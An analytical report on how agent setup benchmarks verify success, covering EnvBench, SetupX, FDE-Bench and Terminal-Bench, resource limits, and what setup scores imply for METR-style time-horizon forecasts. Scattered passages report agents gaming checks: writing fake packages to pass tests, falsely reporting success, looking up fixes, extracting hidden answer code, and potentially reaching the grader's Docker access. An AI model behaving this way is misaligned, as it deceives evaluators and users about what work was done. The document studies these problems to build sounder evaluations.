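Agents often report success when the setup has failed, so a benchmark needs a verifier, a program or procedure that determines whether the setup works after the agent stops. The verifier checks for a success signal, an observation that counts as proof, such as a passing test. The same environments can get very different scores depending on the verifier. In a 2026 comparison, a setup agent succeeded on 90% of projects by a weak signal and on 38% by a stricter one.

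### Eight success signals

The table orders common signals by how much of the program has to work. Most of the examples use tidelog and its invented packages.

| Signal | A broken setup that passes | A working setup that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Imports resolve, without running anything | psycopg2's files are present, but libpq is missing, so tidelog crashes when it loads them | The code still mentions a package from Python 2 that it no longer needs |
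| Install command exits without an error | pip installs harmonics with `--no-deps`, next to the wrong version of arrays | The installer stops while generating documentation |
| Image builds | The image lacks a package that tidelog loads only when it starts | A download server is offline for a minute during the build |
| Tests are found | The tests load, but the database they need is not running | One test file works only on Windows and cannot load on Linux |
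| Tests pass | The agent wrote a fake package that satisfies the tests | tidelog has a bug that rounds a tide height wrongly |
| A documented function runs | `python -m tidelog report` prints a report, but forecasts crash | The README's command uses an option that no longer exists |
| A hidden, task-specific run succeeds | The hidden run requests a forecast, and only the charts are broken | The check expects a particular error code that the task never mentioned |
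| The same holds after replay on a clean machine | The Dockerfile installs the newest releases, which work today and conflict next month | The grader builds the image, then tries to download it from a registry that does not have it |

A benchmark can require replay alongside any of the other signals. Eliseeva and colleagues, for example, ran each agent's script in a fresh container, but for Python projects they checked only for unresolved imports.

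Li and colleagues use a shorter scale that ranks install commands lowest, test commands in the middle, and the main program or integration tests highest. They put ordinary tests in the middle because many replace services with stand-ins or don't run the whole program.

A signal also needs a threshold for success. According to Eliseeva and colleagues, the benchmark for the agent Installamatic requires only one passing test, while the benchmark for ExecutionAgent compares the numbers of passing, failing and skipped tests with the project's CI logs. Pass rates can also mislead, because the test runner may find only part of the test suite in an incomplete environment. If 100 of a project's 1,000 tests load and 90 pass, the pass rate is 90% of the tests found but 9% of the whole suite. Pan and colleagues avoided this problem by using reference test counts.

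The judging rules in *EnvPilot*, like SetupX's definition of a valid environment, allow failures caused by the project's own bugs. An environment fails if the agent never runs a test, the test suite crashes, or an error points to a missing library.

### EnvBench and its import check

Weak signals are popular because they are easy to check. *MEnvAgent* compares six setup benchmarks and lists two, EnvBench (994 repositories) and Repo2Run's benchmark (420), as not using execution to grade. The other four are smaller, with between 12 and 200 repositories.

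EnvBench, which appeared in March 2025, has 329 Python repositories and 665 Java and Kotlin repositories, which run on the Java virtual machine (JVM). A Python setup fails if the static checker pyright finds even one import it cannot resolve. For the JVM repositories, the verifier tries to compile the project. The best of three approaches, a simple GPT-4o agent with a command line, set up 22 of the Python repositories (6.69%) and 196 of the JVM ones (29.47%). These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they were low partly by design, since Eliseeva and colleagues had removed every project that their fixed scripts could set up.

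Scoring by exit code gave very different results, with 310 of the agent's 329 Python scripts (94%) finishing without an error. The researchers had assembled each script from the commands that succeeded during the agent's session, so most of the scripts were bound to run without errors whether or not they installed everything.

The import check was also too strict for some projects. Two of the researchers, who had worked as Python developers, wrote setup scripts for 30 repositories. All 30 scripts ran without an error, but only 20 (66.7%) passed the check. Some projects choose which module to import while they run, which pyright cannot follow, and others refer to obsolete packages. One project still had 248 unresolved imports after an expert had set it up. A perfect agent might therefore score about 67% on the Python projects, although with a sample of 30 the true figure could plausibly be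 anywhere from about 49% to 81%.

The all-or-nothing threshold hid some near misses as well. For the project django-registration, five of the six combinations of model and method produced a script that ran, and each left exactly one import unresolved. (EnvAgent's developers, Cheng and colleagues, later used the name EnvBench for a separate benchmark of 54 repositories, which runs commands inside each finished container.)

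### How SetupX's verdict compares with weaker signals

Zhou and colleagues took the 100 repositories for their SetupX experiments from EnvBench's Python set. They compared the success signals of three older setup tools, such as a finished image or an install command that exits without an error, with a stricter check that tried to import the packages inside the container. Success rates were 23 to 52 percentage points higher under the tools' own signals. The gap was largest for EnvBench's agent, with 90% of its environments passing pyright's check but only 38% passing the stricter one.

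A drop of this kind is expected, because pyright only looks for a package's files, and a compiled package can be present without loading. But the 38% probably reflects more than imports. The difference between 90% and 38% is exactly the 52 points that Zhou and colleagues report as the largest gap to their overall verdict. That verdict also covers documented commands and tests, so some of the failing environments may have imported everything correctly and failed on a command or test.

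The 90% is puzzling too, because it is well above the 66.7% that experts reached with the same checker on projects from the same set. The 100 repositories may have been easier, since Zhou and colleagues kept only projects with tests, or they may have counted repositories with a few unresolved imports as successes. The rise from 6.69% in 2025 to 90% in 2026 therefore can't be read purely as progress, though the newer model probably explains part of it.

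### Language models as judges

SetupX uses two agents, a Prosecutor and a Judge, to reach its verdict. The Prosecutor has full access to the container and the setup record. It tries to import the main packages, runs some of the documented commands and the test suite, and lists charges against the environment. It is instructed to accuse when in doubt. The Judge then runs one or two commands to check each charge, and dismisses the charge if the evidence does not support it or if the fault concerns an optional package or something outside the setup. The environment passes if no charge remains.

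The advantage of this method is that a model can read an error message and decide whether the setup or the project is at fault, which is hard to write as a fixed rule. The drawback is that the score depends on the model's judgement. Zhou and colleagues used qwen3.5-plus both to set up the projects and to judge them, so the model may overlook the same fault twice. The Judge examines only the charges that the Prosecutor has made, so it can correct a wrong failure but not a wrong pass that results from a missed fault.

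The agents could also reach a different verdict if they examined the same container again. Zhou and colleagues do not report repeated verdicts or a comparison with human verdicts for these 100 projects. Occasional misjudgements are unlikely to explain gaps of 23 to 52 points, but they could explain a gap of a few points between two agents.

For 22 larger setups, each covering several connected repositories, Zhou and colleagues instead had three human evaluators rate each result as Full, Mostly, Partial or Shallow. SetupX and Qwen Code, a general coding agent, both reached at least Mostly on 17 of the 22, but SetupX got Full on six and Qwen Code on one. Whether the two agents appear equally good therefore depends on which rating counts as success.

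Some of that difference reflects what the agents did rather than the environments they left behind. In one case, both agents installed the client library for the database TerminusDB and started a working server. SetupX then ran the integration tests, and 122 passed, while Qwen Code stopped after finding the library's tests. The evaluators marked Qwen Code down mainly for stopping there, and also because its Python environment was missing from the PATH. If they had run the integration tests in both containers themselves, they could have compared the two environments directly.

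### Replay grading in FDE-Bench

Ding and colleagues use no language model to grade FDE-Bench, their deployment benchmark. Ordinary code rebuilds every submission on a clean machine and checks that copy, a method called replay grading:

1. Collect only the kinds of file that the task lists, such as Dockerfiles and manifests.
2. Delete the environment in which the agent worked.
3. Combine the files with an untouched copy of the application, then build and start everything again.
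4. Run the hidden checks.

The agent gets no credit for a container it started by hand or a password it entered directly into the cluster. The task description includes a warning about this.

The score combines the four layers of checks from the section on containers: build (b), readiness (r), behaviour (e) and conformance (c). Each letter equals 1 if the deployment passes every check in that layer and 0 otherwise. The score is:

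score = 0.25 × (b + br + bre + brc)

The score multiplies the layers' results, so behaviour and conformance count only if the images build and the containers become ready. A deployment that builds but never becomes ready scores 0.25, and one that fails only on behaviour scores 0.75. A task counts as solved only if it scores 1. In a pilot, Ding and colleagues gave partial credit within the behaviour and conformance layers. A single failed check produced five different scores across seven tasks, because the number of checks varied by task.

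Before a task enters the benchmark, it has to pass a release gate. Ding and colleagues grade a known solution, which must succeed, and three submissions that require no understanding of the task, which must fail:

- the starting files, unchanged;
- configuration files that a program creates by copying values from the specification, without reading the application's code;
- a generic stand-in, which is a tiny web server that answers on the right port.

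None of these three solved any of the 136 tasks. However, the stand-in built and became ready on 100 tasks even though it did not contain the application, so passing the first two layers is weak evidence of a working setup. In a separate test, Ding and colleagues submitted a health check that always succeeds, and it also passed the readiness layer.

### The leak in the task descriptions

Ding and colleagues added the copying program to the gate after they discovered a leak. An audit found that 58 of the 61 fixed values in their hidden checks appeared word for word in the specifications that agents could read. A program that copied the specifications into configuration files solved the pilot tasks outright, so they discarded the pilot results. They then cut the specifications down to what a customer could observe. Each specification now lists the only values it may share with the hidden checks.

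Cutting too much causes the opposite problem, where an agent fails for ignoring a requirement nobody stated. The first release of FDE-Bench graded 63 behaviours that no specification mentioned. In 29 of these cases, the deployment had to stay healthy for a fixed period. Ding and colleagues fixed 56 and found that the remaining seven did not decide the result of any run.

Faulty tasks are also common in better-known coding benchmarks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of tasks are broken in SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark in the style of SWE-bench.

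### Limits on memory, time and steps

A score can change even if the tasks and the verifier stay the same. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* described an experiment on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. The same Claude model attempted the tasks in the same harness under six different limits on memory and processor use. Three of the settings show the pattern:

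| Limit | Infrastructure errors | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| The amount recommended for each task | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | Within noise (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Extra resources up to three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway. Resources beyond that let the model succeed with approaches that need a lot of memory. In one task that requires some statistical modelling, for example, some models start by installing standard data science packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the model has written any code. A model that writes the mathematical code itself can still pass.

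On SWE-bench, where the environment is already set up, giving containers five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Setup tests are probably more sensitive to memory, since installing and compiling packages can take far more of it than editing code. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the container stops. It also recommends being sceptical of score differences below 3 points unless the settings are documented and the same for both models.

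Terminal-Bench has since adopted this approach. For version 4.0, its maintainers ran the tasks with ample resources, then chose limits that did not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach.

FDE-Bench has much stricter limits, allowing 40 tool calls for most tasks and between 20 and 35 minutes. Of the 952 attempts, 226 reached a limit, and all but one of these ran out of tool calls. The grader rebuilds whatever files exist at that point, and 123 of these attempts passed. The other 103 made up about a third of all failures.

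If the benchmark had counted every interrupted attempt as a failure, the average success rate would have been 54.2% instead of 67.1%. If all 103 interrupted failures had succeeded with more steps, the rate would have been 77.9%. A longer step limit would probably raise the rate by much less than that, because only 38 of the 103 had passed both the build and readiness layers.

The limit may also have affected the ranking of models. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro tied, but Terra reached a limit only twice and passed both times, so more steps would not have helped it. DeepSeek reached a limit 53 times and failed 22 of those attempts, so it might have beaten Terra with more steps. A strict limit is reasonable if users care about cost, but the score then partly measures how efficiently a model works.

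### Flaky checks and changing registries

Repeating a test under identical limits can give a different score. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two harnesses. A score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which runs they picked. FDE-Bench has only one run for each model and task, so its results do not show how much its scores vary between runs.

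Some of the variation comes from flaky checks, which can pass or fail on the same environment. FDE-Bench reduces this risk by requiring containers to stay up for a set period without restarting. But timed checks also depend on the grading machine. Two of the release-gate runs failed when the machine was short of memory and passed when it was idle. Ding and colleagues later replayed known solutions to 30 tasks two or three times, and every check gave the same result each time. This suggests the checks are consistent for good solutions, but a deployment that barely meets a time limit could still pass one run and fail the next.

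Leftovers from earlier tasks can also distort a result. In one of SetupX's larger setups, Qwen Code could not use port 80 because a program from a previous task was still using it. Zhou and colleagues list this among the agent's failures, although a clean test machine would have prevented it.

Like old builds, setup tests also become unreliable over time because agents download packages from public registries. FDE-Bench specifies the version of each base image, but a publisher can change an image without changing its version name. Ding and colleagues therefore rerun their known solutions before an evaluation and remove any task whose solution no longer works. This check may miss tasks that have become harder, because a known solution can already specify package versions that still work, while an agent has to find them.

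Terminal-Bench uses its version numbers to show which old results remain valid. If the agent's environment changes, such as by getting more memory, everyone has to rerun the tasks, while a change to the verifier only requires regrading the old runs. Old results stand if the maintainers pin a dependency whose version used to change, but this is safe only if the earlier runs used the pinned version or one that behaves the same way.

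### Passing without doing the task

Agents can also pass by exploiting the verifier, as they did with the fake packages in the previous section. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) treats this as one kind of "unearned pass" and separates it from mistakes in the task or the verifier. In one example, an agent had to add tests to an existing file but put seven working tests in a new file, and the verifier accepted them. The agent had not tried to cheat, so the fix was to correct the task or its checks.

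Better checks may reduce cheating too. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* reports, in its review of earlier work, that agents on the EvilGenie benchmark exploited checks more often when the task was ambiguous or the checks were faulty.

Restricting what an agent can access can lower its score considerably. Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro. When Cursor hid the projects' later change history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

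This remedy is harder to apply to setup, because an agent needs the internet to install packages, and looking up build instructions is a normal part of the job. FDE-Bench allows access to package and image registries, blocks other sites such as GitHub, and logs every request. But grading had no such restrictions, so a submitted Dockerfile could download something then that the agent could not reach while working.

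The grader also has to be out of the agent's reach. In an early version of FDE-Bench, the agent's programs could access the grader's connection to Docker, so an agent could have interfered with its own grading. Ding and colleagues have since blocked this access and now test directly that the agent and grader are separated. They also tried three attacks on the checks on 135 tasks, and none solved any of them. Because they designed both the attacks and the checks, an agent might still find a weakness they missed.

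## What setup results say about forecasts of autonomy

A setup score measures only how often an agent gets a program running. Many forecasts of unsupervised AI work rely instead on the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. The tasks used to measure it start on machines that someone has already prepared. A short calculation shows how much a forecast would change if the agent had to prepare the machine itself.

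### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the method in March 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four files, and the longest take up to 30 hours. The method has four steps:

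1. Skilled professionals attempt each task. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length, t.
2. Each model attempts each task about eight times, with the same tools as the people.
3. The researchers fit a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as tasks get longer, to the model's successes and failures.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon, h.

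The curve gives the probability of success, p:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2 for any β. Because the curve uses the logarithm of task length, going from one hour to two is as large a step as going from ten hours to twenty.

OpenAI's model o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Timing people on the tasks took more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work, and the researchers still had to estimate the lengths of 21 tasks.

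METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it to be how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model also doesn't have an even chance on every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

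### The figures for November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months.

METR needed new tasks because the old ones had become too easy to separate the best models. It had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In January 2026, Cotra had predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March considered that much too conservative. The November figure was close to the original prediction, though the two are only loosely comparable because the tasks had changed.

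The new measurements are also uncertain. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating is another problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and counted attempts to cheat. They detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model METR had run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

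### The same forecast on an unprepared machine

METR's tasks include some configuration. Kwa and colleagues give configuring a common open-source package as an example of a ten-minute task. But the agent starts in an environment that someone built for the task, so it seldom has to get a large, unfamiliar project running before starting the task.

Suppose an agent has to set up a machine and then complete some work on it. It sets up the machine successfully with probability s, and completes the work on a working machine with probability w. If the two are independent, the probability that it finishes the job is s × w.

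To turn this into a time horizon, one needs the steepness of the curve. Kwa and colleagues found that the length at which models succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the length at which they succeed half the time. Taking five times gives β = 0.86. The job as a whole has an even chance when s × w = 0.5, which means:

s / (1 + (t/h)^0.86) = 0.5

t = h × (2s − 1)^1.16

The table applies this to a model with a horizon of 27 hours on a prepared machine. The third column shows the same calculation for 80% reliability, and the last column converts the drop in the 50% horizon into months of progress at the current doubling time of 3.6 months.

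| Setup succeeds (s) | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Delay in the 50% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 hours | 5.4 hours | None |
| 0.9 | 20.8 hours | 2.4 hours | 1.3 months |
| 0.7 | 9.3 hours | None | 5.5 months |

If one setup in ten fails, the 50% horizon shrinks by less than a quarter, but the 80% horizon shrinks by more than half. If three in ten fail, no task is short enough for the agent to finish 80% of the time, because it can't succeed more often than its setup does. For the same reason, there is no 50% horizon once half of setups fail. The exact figures depend on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With three setups in ten failing, the 50% horizon is 10.8 hours if the 80% horizon was a quarter of the 50% horizon before setup failures were counted, and 8.3 hours if it was a sixth.

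Both values of s are realistic for some kinds of setup. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on more than 90% of tasks in both the Python and deployment tests described earlier, while the seven mostly cheaper models in *FDE-Bench* averaged 67%. A model with a 27-hour horizon would probably do better than those seven on the same tasks, so the bottom row of the table describes a strong model facing unusually hard setups.

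The calculation probably exaggerates the loss, because setup and work are unlikely to be independent. A large, old and badly documented project is harder both to install and to change. If the agent fails setup only on jobs whose work it would have failed anyway, an s above 0.5 doesn't lower the 50% horizon. An agent that notices a failed setup and starts again also has a higher s, according to the retry formula in the section on finishing.

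A person would also have to prepare the machine, so setup time could be counted as part of the task's length. Suppose setup takes a person an hour. For a model with a 27-hour time horizon, the curve gives a 94% chance of success on a one-hour task. If setup were no harder for AI than other work of the same length, the setup success rate s would be about 0.94, and the horizon for the remaining work would be just under 24 hours. Only a setup success rate well below 94% would show a particular weakness at setup that the time horizon doesn't reflect.

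A constant loss of this kind has a limited effect on long-range forecasts. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with o1, an earlier OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes. If the horizon doubles every 218 days, then about 4.8 years after o1's release models would reach tasks that take a person a month. Halving o1's horizon delays that date by only 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long delays it by another 4.8 years. A distant forecast therefore depends most on whether models improve more slowly at setup than at the rest of the work.

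### METR's analysis of messiness

Kwa and colleagues looked for something similar in their own tasks. They listed 16 properties that make real work messier than a benchmark and gave each of the longer tasks one point for every property it had. Several of the properties are typical of setup work:

- the agent cannot easily return to the starting state;
- the environment changes even if the agent does nothing;
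- it is hard to tell whether the agent's own action caused an effect;
- the agent has to gather information that it could not have known in advance;
- the task provides no way to check the answer.

The tasks scored 3.2 out of 16 on average, and none scored above 8. For comparison, the researchers would give writing a good research paper a score between 9 and 15.

Each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8.1 percentage points, after controlling for task length. On the curve used above, that is equivalent to shortening the 50% horizon by about a third. Messiness explained a quarter of the variation that task length did not (R² = 0.251). Kwa and colleagues warn that they chose properties they expected to make tasks harder for the models of the time, so the effect may be smaller for later models.

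The trend was about the same for messy and clean tasks. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks shorter than an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the cleaner half. This suggests that messy work does not hold models back permanently, though the tasks covered only a limited range of messiness.

Disorder can also hinder people more than it hinders models. In one task, the agent had to find a fact in a collection of research papers. The researchers replaced the folder names with random numbers, gave the files meaningless names and made the question vaguer. The time people needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. When the question left out the phrase, o1 searched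 more widely.

### The case that clean benchmarks overstate autonomy

Some critics argue that time horizons exaggerate what agents can do alone, because real work depends on facts that nobody wrote down. A server may need a setting that only one engineer remembers, or a project may build only with a library that its developers installed years ago.

METR's own data provide some of the best evidence for this view. Kwa and colleagues compared maintainers of METR's code with skilled contractors who had never seen it, using several real issues from that code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, and the models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. At those ratios, 27 hours of a newcomer's work might take a maintainer 1.5 to 5.5 hours, though the comparison rests on only four issues. The simplest issue was to add short comments to ten Python files. A maintainer finished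 it in five minutes, but the models failed all 30 attempts.

Studies of everyday work support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

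The investor Ramez Naam tried to estimate the difference using data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published about their own use of AI. According to Faisal, Naam estimated that the horizon for real work at 80% reliability was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times as long.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* makes a related criticism, that no model had passed 30% on the messier half of METR's tasks. Messier tasks also tend to be longer, which partly explains that figure, and newer models have since outperformed the ones it describes.

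This is good evidence that a time horizon overstates how much ordinary work an agent can do, but much weaker evidence that setup is the reason. Employees at OpenAI and Google presumably gave the models access to working machines, so most of that difference probably comes from missing context and stricter judgement of the results. METR found in later work that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of using automatic tests.

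The evidence from setup tasks is mixed. In *Build-Bench*, giving the agent the correct instructions helped considerably, so missing documentation clearly mattered. But letting the agent search for the instructions gave about three-quarters of the same gain. Much of what a public project leaves out of its README is available online, though the same is not true of a company's private servers, which benchmark builders can rarely access.

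### The case that setup is a passing weakness

The opposing argument is that developers can train models to do setup because a program can check the result. Reinforcement learning requires many tasks and a quick way to tell success from failure. Public repositories provide both the tasks and tests that can roughly check whether setup worked.

Agents now prepare such training environments in bulk, in systems such as SetupAgent, RAT and Scale-SWE. The builder usually gives an agent a repository, has it install everything in a container, runs the project's tests, and keeps the environment if the tests behave as expected. A low success rate is tolerable because the builder can discard the failures. RAT got the tests to load for 44% of the projects in Pan and colleagues' comparison. At that rate, 100,000 similar repositories would yield 44,000 environments.

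Most of these environments are meant for training models to write and repair code. They give a model little practice at setup because the software it needs is already installed. But a developer can turn each one into a setup task by deleting the installed software and asking the model to restore it. The developer then knows that the task has a solution. Not knowing this made earlier build benchmarks hard to interpret.

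Broader evidence suggests that AI improves quickly at this kind of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all mainly in programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers and developers have focused their training. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks.

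METR's November tests included open-ended tasks, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the models' evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models reached "borderline above the bar" in designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

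Setup is mostly verifiable. If the argument is right, a low setup score from 2025 or early 2026 reflects what developers had not yet trained for, and is a poor guide to what AI will be unable to do in a few years.

The argument has some weak points, though. Discarding failed environments removes the hardest setups from training, which are the ones models most need to practice. Training on a weak success signal could also make agents more likely to cheat, because writing a fake package to pass the tests would earn the same reward as installing the real one.

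Nor does practice at writing setup scripts necessarily teach a model to recover from mistakes, as PIPer's lower score on Terminal-Bench after training suggests.

### How scores changed from 2025 to late 2026

Terminal-Bench has the longest series of published scores on command-line work, but its tasks cover much more than setup, and they have changed several times. The first version appeared in May 2025 with 80 tasks, and version 2.0 in November 2025 with 89, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*.

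In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1, which repaired 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* explains that some had stopped working properly because outside software had changed after the benchmark was built. Others gave valid solutions too little time or memory, or had instructions that did not match the tests. The repairs alone raised Claude Opus 4.6's score in Claude Code by 12.1%.

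The table includes a score for the first version of Terminal-Bench from LLM Stats' *Terminal-Bench*, which collects developers' self-reported figures. It also includes scores for version 2.1 from Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard and Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. Terminus 2 is a harness that Terminal-Bench provides.

| Version | Model | Harness | Score | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not stated | 50.0% | LLM Stats |
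| 2.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 (May 2026) | Terminus 2 | 66.1% | Terminal-Bench |
| 2.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Terminus 2 | 74.6% | Terminal-Bench |
| 2.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol (by October 2026) | Terminus 2 | 85.8% | Vals AI |
| 2.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 (by October 2026) | Terminus 2 | 87.6% | Vals AI |
| 3.0 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Not stated | 21.1% | Terminal-Bench |
| 3.0 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Not stated | 34.4% | Terminal-Bench |

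Scores from different versions are not comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol's score dropped from 85.8% to 34.4% between versions 2.1 and 3.0 because the tasks became harder. Comparing the 50.0% from 2025 with the 34.4% from 2026 would wrongly suggest that models had got worse.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 breaks the series of comparable scores again. It fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, including two that had become too easy and two whose solutions were publicly available online. It also has new time and memory limits, so its scores are not comparable with those for 3.0. Old runs on 4.0, however, can be included in the 4.1 results after regrading.

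Even within one version, the choice of harness can make models harder to compare. On version 2.1, Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.4% in Terminus 2 and 66.3% in Google's own harness, Gemini CLI. Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher in Claude Code (69.7%) than in Terminus 2 (66.1%), though that difference could be chance. GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same in OpenAI's Codex (87.3% in Terminus 2 and 87.4% in Codex). A developer's own announcement may use whichever harness suits its model best.

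The fairest comparison in the table is between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5, which ran on the same version in the same harness. The failure rate fell from 33.9% to 12.4% in about five months. Some of the drop may come from different settings, since Terminal-Bench tested one model and Vals AI the other. If the curve from the time-horizon calculation applies here, the drop equals a little more than two doublings of the horizon, which is faster than one doubling every 3.6 months. Vals AI no longer runs version 2.1 on new models.

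There is much less evidence on setup alone. The best comparison comes from *SetupBench*, where GPT-5.4 scored 14 points higher per run than GPT-4.1 inside HerAgent. The two models are about eleven months apart, and on the same curve the improvement equals only one doubling. Setup would then be improving more slowly than the time horizon, contrary to the prediction from the argument about training.

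One comparison is not enough to establish this. HerAgent already compensates for some of a weak model's mistakes, and a few of the repositories may be impossible to set up within the harness's limits, which would cap the better model's score. GPT-5.4 also predates the fastest gains on Terminal-Bench. The much larger rise on EnvBench's Python projects is not reliable evidence either, because the repositories and possibly the scoring rule differed. Finding out which trend is typical would require running the models of 2025 and late 2026 on the same setup tasks, in the same harness and with a strict verifier.

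### Which forecasts setup scores should move

Setup results should hardly change forecasts about work on prepared machines. If a company starts all its agents from one prepared image, setup is almost certain to succeed, and the time horizon needs no correction for setup failures.

Setup scores matter more to forecasts about agents that move between unfamiliar projects without help, such as an agent that tests newly published research code. Forecasters can apply the formula above to these agents if the setup score comes from similar projects and a strict check. The choice of check can matter more than the choice of model. Zhou and colleagues report scores of 90% and 38% for EnvBench's agent, depending on the check. A score of 90% would shorten the 50% horizon by about a quarter, while at 38% the agent would have no 50% horizon because it would fail at setup more than half the time.

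Accounting for setup failures changes a forecast most when the forecast depends on high reliability. A company that wants agents to finish 80% of their jobs unattended cannot tolerate many failed setups, even if the agents are excellent programmers. Detecting failures better would help the company almost as much as installing software better, because a person can take over when an agent reports a failure.

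Current setup scores should have little effect on forecasts of events several years away, such as when AI will complete month-long tasks. Even the loss of almost two-thirds of the horizon in the table amounts to less than six months of progress at the present pace. Slow improvement on setup tasks would be a better reason to push such dates back, but the single comparison on *SetupBench* is too weak to justify doing so.

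Rising setup scores are also a poor reason to expect faster progress on open-ended work. An agent that can install any research project still has to choose a worthwhile experiment, and METR's tests suggest that models are getting better at this kind of judgement but remain unreliable. Setup scores may be more closely linked to progress on maintaining running systems. Diagnosing a slow memory leak, or a service that fails only under load, takes judgement, even though a program can check the repair. Agents did badly at such problems in *DevOps-Gym*, but they used models that are now several releases old.

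Evaluations of autonomous replication, such as RepliBench, test whether an AI system could keep copies of itself running without human help, and they also include deployment steps. Higher setup and deployment scores are a reason to raise the estimated chance that a system completes those steps. But replication would require other abilities too, and a failure in any of them would stop the attempt. Better deployment can therefore raise the estimate for replication as a whole, but not above the estimate for the least likely of the other steps.

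## A test built from real build and configuration failures

This section proposes a benchmark that would choose its tasks in proportion to how often each cause of setup failure has been recorded. None of the benchmarks described so far did this, and nobody has built the proposed one. It is meant to measure how often an agent gets a bare or broken machine working, which kinds of fault stop the agent, and how far a user can trust the agent's report.

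The idea of matching recorded causes comes from fault injection, the practice of deliberately putting faults into a working system. *ProFIPy* (2020), which presents a fault-injection tool, credits Christmansson and Chillarege with proposing that testers inject faults into an operating system in the same proportions as its users had encountered them.

### Strata and weights

The solvable tasks fall into five groups, or strata, which follow the table of causes in the second section:

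| Stratum | Weight | Recorded evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or incompatible dependencies | 0.30 | 27% to 63% of build failures in the Java studies |
| Toolchain and native code | 0.25 | 1% of build failures by error message, but an older Java version repairs 52% of failures on the newest |
| Wrong settings | 0.20 | 5% or 6% of failed builds, but at least 70% of configuration errors in running systems |
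| Conflicts between components | 0.15 | 12% to 30% of parameter mistakes |
| External services | 0.10 | About 8% of outages with a known cause |

The weights are a judgement, because the studies behind them counted different things. The first two strata get just over half the weight because an agent usually has to build a project before running it. The other three get more weight than their frequency in build logs would justify, because most of the faults they cover appear only once a program is running. Failing tests have no stratum because they usually indicate a fault in the source code.

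Every stratum has 64 tasks, whatever its weight. If the sizes followed the weights, only 32 of the 320 tasks would cover external services, too few for a useful score on that stratum. Equal sizes make the weighted total only about 6% less precise than proportional sizes would.

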